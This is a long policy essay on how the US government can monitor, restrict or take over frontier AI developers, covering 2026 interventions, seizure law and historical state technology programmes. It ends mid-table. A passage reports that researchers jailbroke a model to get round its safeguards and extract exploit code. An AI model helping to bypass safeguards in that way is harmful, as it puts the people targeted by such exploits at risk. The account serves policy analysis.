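In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would gain control of frontier AI step by step, through soft nationalisation. They listed 13 sets of levers that officials can use to monitor or manage a company, limit what it trains and whom it serves, impose security rules, or take a financial share. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to near-complete control. For example, the government could start by restricting what a company's researchers may disclose, then stop them from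 working for rival states, and in an extreme case require them to work for the government.

Cheng and Katzke expected officials to choose whichever combination of measures dealt with the current threat, and to go further if it failed, rather than follow a fixed order. They thought outright consolidation unlikely because American politicians favour private competition, the companies are enormous, and their AI laboratories are closely tied to their other businesses. Moreover, the government mainly wants control over uses such as cyber operations and weapons, which it can get without running a chatbot business.

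Critics replied that legal and commercial obstacles would matter much less if officials feared that AI could escape human control. The objection is fair, and Cheng and Katzke accept that total nationalisation is possible as a last resort. The Cairo Review identifies four events that could push Washington towards more control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock from abroad.

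### From voluntary testing to seizure

The government's weakest power is to ask companies to let it test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements, which let it warn of a danger but not block a release. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had completed more than 40 assessments by then. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

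A reporting duty gives officials information that a company might prefer to keep private. President Biden imposed one by executive order in 2023, using the Defense Production Act's power to demand information needed for national defence. Developers had to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times what Switzerland's Apertus needed. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026), whereas a duty written into law by Congress would have stayed in force.

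The Act also lets the president make a company accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. The Pentagon could use this power to get 50,000 chips from a cloud company ahead of commercial customers, though it would have to pay for them. The power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to keep researchers in their jobs. Commerce Department rules also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale.

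Anthropic could have made both arguments if Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had carried out his February threat to use the Act to obtain Claude without the company's limits. A court might still have sided with the Pentagon, because the Act gives the president wide discretion. Priority orders work better for obtaining a model than for stopping one, although a president could halt a developer's training by sending its chips elsewhere.

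Seizure is the strongest power, and the president cannot use it without authorisation from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had exceeded his authority. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. Two laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

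Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case gave later courts their main test. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An executive order seizing OpenAI would therefore be legally weak without a new statute. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses priority military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories, and a court might not apply it to an AI model.

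Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, normally its market value. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, buying out OpenAI's owners would cost about 1.4 times what the United States spent on defence in 2024. Taking only a copy of the weights might still require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

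The government usually owes no compensation for a rule that only delays a release, even if the developer loses hundreds of millions of dollars. Courts make exceptions for restrictions that destroy nearly all of a property's value or otherwise go too far. Control therefore costs the government much less than ownership, which supports Cheng and Katzke's prediction.

### Four interventions in 2026

| Measure | Who decided | Authority | Result |
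|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | President Trump | Power to direct federal agencies | A voluntary system for access before release |
| Restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export control law, though its reach is disputed | Both models went offline worldwide, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | No legal order | About 20 companies got access first, with public release set for 9 July |
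| Accord on AI safety, 29 September | Six companies and President Trump | A voluntary promise | Commitments to internal controls and outside audits |

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a system under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore come before the first outside users get the model, which may be earlier than public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

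Ten days later, officials used a different law to force two models offline. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

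The government had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, meaning they could get around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

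The administration gave a different account. Its former AI adviser, David Sacks, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. An official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

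Anthropic's comparison is the more useful evidence, because restricting Fable 5 does little good if attackers can get the same help from another model. But the company had a strong interest in the result, and the government did not publish a technical case for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

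Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company made the new offers after losing its best products for over two weeks.

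### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department has often used such letters to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes.

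The restriction fit export law poorly. It applied to nearly all foreigners, but the rule the department cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether users received any controlled technology. Users receive Fable 5's answers but not its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

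The department could reply that foreign developers can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. That risk is real, but the argument would be difficult to win because of how the rules treat a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

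Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The House would have had little reason to do so if existing law clearly covered remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

### A request that is hard to refuse

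OpenAI received no such order, but the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

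CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. When OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July, a White House official denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had approved it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted."

That was probably legally correct. But Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI agreed to the limits, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. It also had no formal decision to appeal. OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

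In August the White House agreed on a review system with leading companies but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the system covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Companies may also have to limit their own employees' access during the review. This would address a danger that release rules do not cover, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

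The August system appears to leave out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a review, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also matters for safety, because nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

The September accord covers more of a developer's work but has less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and report to an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcement in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'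 safety commitments*.

An auditor could still make the accord useful by publishing what it tested and which problems the company left unsolved. The signatories accepted that turning the promises into law might eventually make sense, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

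On 30 November Amodei published an outline for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
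- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even stronger one.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the power to block would cover training and internal use as well as public release, under a defined administrative process. This would give the government far more control than it has under the June order. Amodei opposes a general pause, and says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

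Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect it from competitors. In August 2026 he attacked an earlier plan for a testing body, which Amodei supported, as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that approvals would take years and let China win.

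Compliance costs partly support his argument. If testing cost $20 million per model, it would take 0.04% of OpenAI's $50 billion annualised revenue but half the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million. A law could avoid much of this burden on start-ups by covering only the most capable models and charging developers according to their size. Hot Air also raises the concern that many potential evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Congress could bar evaluators from taking developers' money and fund them through an industry levy instead.

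A waiting period would also shorten the American lead. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind and their developers keep the same pace, a 90-day delay could erase nearly half of that lead, and two delays in a year could erase most of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could do other work while they waited, and Chinese developers learn partly from American models.

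Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to limit the cost and length of reviews, but it doesn't show that the risks are imaginary or that Amodei's motives are purely commercial. The proposals would restrict Anthropic too. Some critics want much stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

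Neither approach is likely to become law soon, because Trump opposes binding rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override. Narrower measures, such as better protection for model weights, have a better chance.

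### When delay is worth the cost

Because a developer bears only part of the harm its model could cause, a delay can benefit society even if it costs the company a lot. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to a company's revenue, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $411 million. The delay would be worthwhile if it gave testers more than a roughly 0.4% chance of preventing an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. If users lost another $411 million by waiting, the chance would have to be above 0.8%.

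Delaying a model's release is much harder to justify when the same capability is already available elsewhere. Officials should therefore assess what the model adds beyond existing tools, as well as whether it can do something dangerous.

Government can also act quickly. Anthropic shut down its models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, whereas Congress might have debated a law for months. But speed is valuable only if officials have identified the right danger, and a mistake does damage just as quickly. Customers, including Americans whom the order did not cover, lost access in the middle of their work.

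Elected officials are more accountable to the public than company executives are, but only if people can see what the officials decide. The June letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it, and the August rules remained private. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI publicly, according to Nolan.

Secrecy also makes favouritism difficult to rule out. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department was responding to a specific report, so this doesn't prove retaliation, but officials had published no standard that anyone could use to check their decision.

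Foreign customers also have reason to worry about losing access. A German company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight because of a dispute in Washington. The Cairo Review warns that such interventions make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive. A 19-day outage is unlikely to make many companies abandon better American models, but repeated shutdowns would make switching more likely, and American safeguards would no longer cover the users who left.

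### What a fair procedure needs

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could work as follows:

| Requirement | Possible rule | What happened with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials define unacceptable risks and compare each model with those already available | The letter gave no specific details of the danger |
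| Deadline | A developer may release its model if officials reach no decision within 30 days | The controls lasted 18 days, while the two sides negotiated |
| Reasons | Officials give a written technical finding, and cleared company staff can see secret evidence | Anthropic says it initially received only verbal evidence |
| Appeal | An independent panel with security clearances rules within ten days | Anthropic had to persuade the government that had restricted its models |

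Officials can publish the criteria without revealing the test questions. Anthropic has proposed judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. A public body should set the final standard, because Anthropic would benefit from one that treated jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

Officials would sometimes need to restrict a model immediately rather than wait 30 days, for example if attackers were using it to shut down hospitals. The law could allow an emergency order that expires after 14 days unless officials show the panel evidence for extending it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the restriction by 26 June. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models, and the panel could have asked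 CAISI to repeat the tests.

The law should also require officials to record informal requests. Otherwise, they could avoid the deadline and the appeal by asking a company to delay a release voluntarily, as they did with GPT-5.6. An annual count of formal orders, informal requests and days of delay for each developer would help Congress notice this. If there were almost no formal orders but releases were still being delayed, or if one company waited much longer than rivals with similar models, legislators should ask to see the evidence for the delays.

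## What earlier state-run technology programmes show

People who want governments to do more than regulate private AI developers often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Both programmes met a public goal, but private companies did most of the work. Lesser-known programmes with similar ambitions achieved much less.

### Six programmes compared

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo put astronauts on the Moon. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to advance machine intelligence through its Strategic Computing Initiative, while Japan's trade and industry ministry pursued a similar aim with its Fifth Generation project. The US government helped fund SEMATECH, a group of American chipmakers. Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to develop and buy Covid-19 vaccines.

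| Programme | Goal | Public cost at the time | Who did the work | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $2.2bn | Companies and universities, mostly in state-owned plants | Two bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945 | State monopoly, loosened in 1954 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | People on the Moon and safely back by 1970 | $19.4bn | Mostly NASA's contractors | Six landings, the first in July 1969 | NASA shrank |
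| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for military use | about $1bn | Companies and universities | Research advances, few commercial products | Merged into a supercomputing programme |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that could reason | about $400m | A central institute, with researchers on loan from companies | Working prototypes with few users | The ministry gave the software away |
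| SEMATECH, with public funding 1988–96 | Catching up with Japan in chipmaking | about $100m a year | Fourteen chipmakers, which paid half the cost | American companies regained the lead in world sales | Members continued without federal money |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | about $18bn | Drug companies | Two vaccines in December 2020, but most doses came late | Companies now sell the vaccines commercially |

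The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and the Apollo programme $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Each programme took 0.4% of US national income in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026.

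The atomic bomb project cost nearly 15 times its first estimate, which was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Congressional leaders approved the money in early 1944 without knowing what it was for. Legislators would be unlikely to fund a peacetime AI programme on those terms, and they would have good reason to refuse.

### Public goals and private staff

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, recruited dozens of companies, including General Electric, Chrysler and Monsanto, according to the Nuclear Museum. He wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium. In November 1942 its executives told him that regular production might be possible in 1945 but was unlikely.

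DuPont took the job anyway. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* explains that the government paid the company's costs, protected it against losses and kept all the patents. DuPont limited its fee to one dollar because critics had accused it of profiting from the First World War. In return it insisted on complete control of the work, so its managers and engineers ran the project, but the government had set the goal and would have covered the losses if it failed.

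NASA relied on contractors just as heavily. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that contractors employed 376,700 people on NASA's work in 1965, compared with 34,300 at the agency itself. NASA's first administrator disliked expanding the government payroll and hoped that contracts would strengthen the aerospace industry.

Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government took on more financial risk with some companies than with others. It helped pay for Moderna's trials, so taxpayers would have lost that money if the vaccine had failed. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer could afford to develop its own vaccine, while Moderna was a much smaller company with no product on the market.

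SEMATECH's members paid half the cost and had a large say in the research. They first planned to develop manufacturing methods in a shared plant, then shifted money towards the American companies that made their equipment. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9%. The companies may have stopped duplicating each other's work. If so, the savings gave them reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and the federal money may have added little research. American chipmakers recovered, though a trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for microprocessors also helped them.

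These contracts matter more for AI policy than the numbers of public and private employees. A government can set the goal and bear the risk while a company does the work, or it can promise to buy a result and leave the risk to the company.

### The nuclear monopoly

After the war, the US government kept control of nuclear technology through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of weapons, research and technical information. The government owned every reactor and every plant that made bomb material. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call this a "virtual Government monopoly". But the Commission hired private companies to operate its plants and laboratories (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

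The US government's postwar monopoly on nuclear technology held back civilian nuclear power, because companies could not own a reactor or see much of the information they needed to design one. It also did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union had justified the secrecy, but by 1954 the same rivalry had become a reason to relax it. Officials feared that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it developed nuclear power first. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors under licence and gave them more technical data, though the government kept ownership of the fuel.

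Companies were cautious because reactors were expensive and an accident could be disastrous. No American utility chose a large nuclear plant on cost alone, without government help, until December 1963. Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964, 18 years after creating the government monopoly. A government that takes over a technology may therefore need a long time to return it to private companies, even when it wants to.

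The 1954 Act also made the Commission responsible for promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it, while it continued to make weapons. The Commission approved a reactor in Michigan although its own safety advisers had reservations. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all three jobs properly, and that the conflict gradually undermined public confidence in its safety work. A state body that built frontier models and also decided whether they were safe to release would have the same problem.

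### Effects on the wider economy

Supporters of large programmes often say the technology will benefit the rest of the economy. Economists have tested this claim for wartime research and the space race, with very different results.

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded work on radar, penicillin, early computing and the first stages of the atomic bomb project. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all 2,254 of its contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. They grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with different shares.

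Before the war, patenting in these clusters followed similar trends. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40–50% more patents a year than those with no funding. The wartime contractors' own patents and later government contracts do not explain the difference. New companies moved in or started up near existing ones, and inventors could learn from one another. In the technologies that received the most wartime money, patenting also grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France.

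The office chose projects for military need rather than commercial promise, which makes the comparison more convincing, but it did not choose places at random. Some clusters may also have gained inventors at the expense of others, though the international comparison makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the result today because the research system is now much larger and more international, and because earlier attempts to create technology hubs have often disappointed.

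Space spending had narrower effects. NASA tended to hire companies that were already good at the work and might have grown anyway. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) accounted for this by using declassified CIA reports to identify the technologies in the Soviet space programme. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties had a head start, then compared the growth of those industries with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

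*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) reports that the space industries grew by 35–50%, but that other industries in the same and neighbouring counties gained little. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for general government spending (Florida State University, 2026). Companies hired more people and produced more, but they did not become noticeably more productive, even decades later.

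The 30-cent figure is uncertain, since the 2023 version of the study put it at about $1.60. But in both versions, the economists found no local technological spillovers and no sign that NASA's money did more for growth than ordinary public spending. Their data cover only manufacturing in large urban counties, so they miss benefits in other industries and from NASA's spending at universities and its own laboratories.

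The studies suggest that a programme's wider benefits depend on the kind of work it funds. Wartime contracts advanced fields such as microwave electronics that many industries could use, whereas Kantor describes the Moon landing as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas. The studies do not show that wartime research was a better investment than Apollo, because patents and output are different measures. Whalley advises valuing a mission for what it sets out to do. A government that expects wider benefits from an AI programme should therefore explain who will be able to use the results, especially if it plans to keep them secret.

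### Clear targets, one buyer and known science

Budget size does not explain which programmes succeeded. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the United States spent $118 billion on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars. That is almost as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost together, but observers have generally considered the energy research less successful. This spending was spread over 35 years, and its managers had to pursue several goals that could conflict, including cheaper energy and a cleaner environment.

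Energy research also needed private customers. The government created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel projects that companies considered too risky, but the programme ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects* point out that the bomb and the Moon landing had only one customer, the government, which did not need to make a profit, and that neither project depended on widespread adoption by individuals and companies.

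DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had military customers but no stable goals. It promised an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, while also paying for new chips and computers. Its managers tried at least eight ways of organising the work, according to John Alic's review *Computer technology* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) found that even people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals. The programme's best-known product was a parallel computer, which splits a task among many processors. Federal agencies and defence contractors bought 90% of these machines, and the company that made them went bankrupt.

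Successful programmes also began with science that people largely understood. Physicists already knew how a nuclear chain reaction should work when the Army took over the bomb project. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80% of the money went on plants to make uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. Vaccine developers could likewise build on years of research into related coronaviruses. Strategic Computing, by contrast, needed software with something like common sense, which nobody knew how to write. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the programme's history, suggests that many of the programme's aims were premature.

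### Backing several approaches

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not know which method would work, so he paid for several. His plants produced both enriched uranium and plutonium, either of which could fuel a bomb, and used three methods to enrich the uranium. He also spent $27 million on heavy water in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors. Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, also backed several options, supporting six vaccines based on three technologies. American regulators authorised three within a year, but never approved two of the others.

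DARPA intended Strategic Computing's chips, computers and software to support one another, so the programme was closer to needing all its parts to work than to needing just one of several alternatives. For example, an agency that backs four independent approaches, each with a 40% chance of success, has an 87% chance that at least one works. If it instead needs four components to work together, and each independently has an 80% chance, the whole system has only a 41% chance.

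Japan's Fifth Generation project relied heavily on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute built special parallel machines to run these programs. The machines worked, but ordinary computers improved quickly, and few companies wanted to rewrite their software for an unfamiliar machine. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

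An AI programme could make the same mistake by designing its own chips around today's models. Supporting several teams would help only if their methods really differed, because teams training similar models on similar data could all fail for the same reason.

### The trouble with famous examples

Advocates of large programmes cite Apollo far more often than the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. If a government ran 20 programmes and five succeeded, its success rate would be 25%, but someone who remembered the five successes and only one failure would think it was 83%. The six programmes here have a similar bias, since historians and economists prefer to study large projects with good records. They therefore cannot be used to estimate the success rate of state technology programmes in general.

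A good result also does not prove that the decision was sound. DuPont's executives may have been right that the odds were poor, in which case Groves was lucky as well as capable. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, but Wellerstein argues that Germany was not close to building one, because it never turned its scientific knowledge into an industrial programme. American leaders could not be sure of this in 1942, so their decision may still have been reasonable, but they learned it only after building most of the plants.

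Apparent failures also need careful judgement. Alic thinks it would be misleading to dismiss Strategic Computing as a failure, because computing research can take decades to yield useful products, as it did with the internet. This is a fair defence of basic research, but the same argument could excuse almost any disappointing programme, so officials should state at the start what they expect and by when.

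The historical record may be incomplete. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing but later withdrew its support. One of its office directors feared that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that opponents would use an unfavourable one against the agency. The two historians never got full access to DARPA's files and found many of the best documents in former employees' attics and garages.

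### Where frontier AI differs

No company had a plutonium business in 1942 or a Moon rocket in 1961, so the government was paying for work that would not otherwise have happened. Private investors already fund frontier AI on a larger scale. DuPont could give up its patents and profits because atomic weapons were a sideline that it planned to leave after the war, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would be giving up its main business. In this respect SEMATECH, which helped an existing industry, is a closer comparison than the Manhattan Project. It is uncertain how much SEMATECH added to what the industry would have done anyway, and government funding for frontier AI may have the same problem.

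AI developers also have millions of customers who want different things. A state project that served only the military would have the advantage of a single buyer, but it would lose the revenue from wide commercial use and the information that such use provides about mistakes. If it served everyone, its managers would face conflicting demands like those that made energy research difficult.

An AI model is harder to protect than the atomic bomb was, because the finished product is a file. Soviet spies stole information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants before it could test one. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Controlling chips cannot undo that theft, but it gives a government some of the power that controlling uranium once did, because training the next model still takes a huge computing cluster.

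Frontier AI also has no obvious end point. Everyone could see whether astronauts had returned from the Moon, and NASA could then cut back. Its share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.9% in 1970. A government that set out to build "superintelligence" would first have to agree on a test for it, and a rival's next model would always be a reason to continue. Developers have a fairly good idea of how to make models more capable, but they cannot yet guarantee that a very capable model will behave as intended. A programme could therefore reach its capability target long before anyone knew how to use the result safely.

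Some narrower problems in AI do have a clear test of success. A government could pay three teams $50 million each to protect model weights in different ways, and promise another $300 million for the first system that withstands six months of attacks by government testers. If all three failed, taxpayers would lose $150 million instead of $450 million, and officials would know that the problem was harder than they had thought.

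## Deciding on a single state-led project

A centralised project would put all of a country's frontier AI development under state direction. Americans have debated the idea since 2024, when a former OpenAI researcher predicted such a project and a congressional commission recommended something similar.

### What the proposals say

The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, he predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He did not think the state had to own the companies, which might instead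 work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers.

By December 2026 the companies had not merged, and the government's early access to their models was still formally voluntary. The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has not yet ended. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and treats this as contingency planning.

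The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress in 2024 was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. It offered no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

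The Commission's recommendation does not require companies to merge. Congress could carry it out by giving long contracts to several competing developers, so it supports a centralised project less than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The goal is also unclear, because the Commission defines AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain but adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A model could meet the first standard years before the second.

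### The argument for one project

The case for centralising runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to control it a decisive military advantage.
2. Private companies cannot stop foreign intelligence services from stealing it.
3. Companies that compete with each other will not slow down when safety requires it.
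4. Elected governments should command decisive weapons, and company executives should not.
5. Regulation and contracts cannot solve these problems in time.
6. The state should therefore bring frontier development into one project.

Even if theft, racing and unaccountable executives are serious problems, they justify a single state-led project only if the government can't deal with them while several companies keep competing. That depends largely on whether regulation and contracts are too slow. Aschenbrenner thinks they are, because he expects AI to automate AI research and speed up progress until the situation changes every week. Officials would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up. That would be hard for a regulator, but the government can already act quickly without owning anything, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models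 in June 2026.

### Whether one project would be harder to rob

The security argument starts from the premise that the companies are poorly protected against espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Aschenbrenner would vet and monitor researchers, have them work in secure rooms, limit their freedom to leave and put guards around the data centres.

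Developers probably need government help to protect their model weights from a determined state. The RAND Corporation ranks the security of model weights on five levels, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs. But the government could help several companies at once.

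*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, compares a single project with several. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and more money to spend on each. It is also a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

Suppose four developers each face an independent 10% chance a year of losing their best model to a foreign state:

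| Arrangement | Yearly chance of theft from each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, as now | 10% | 34% |
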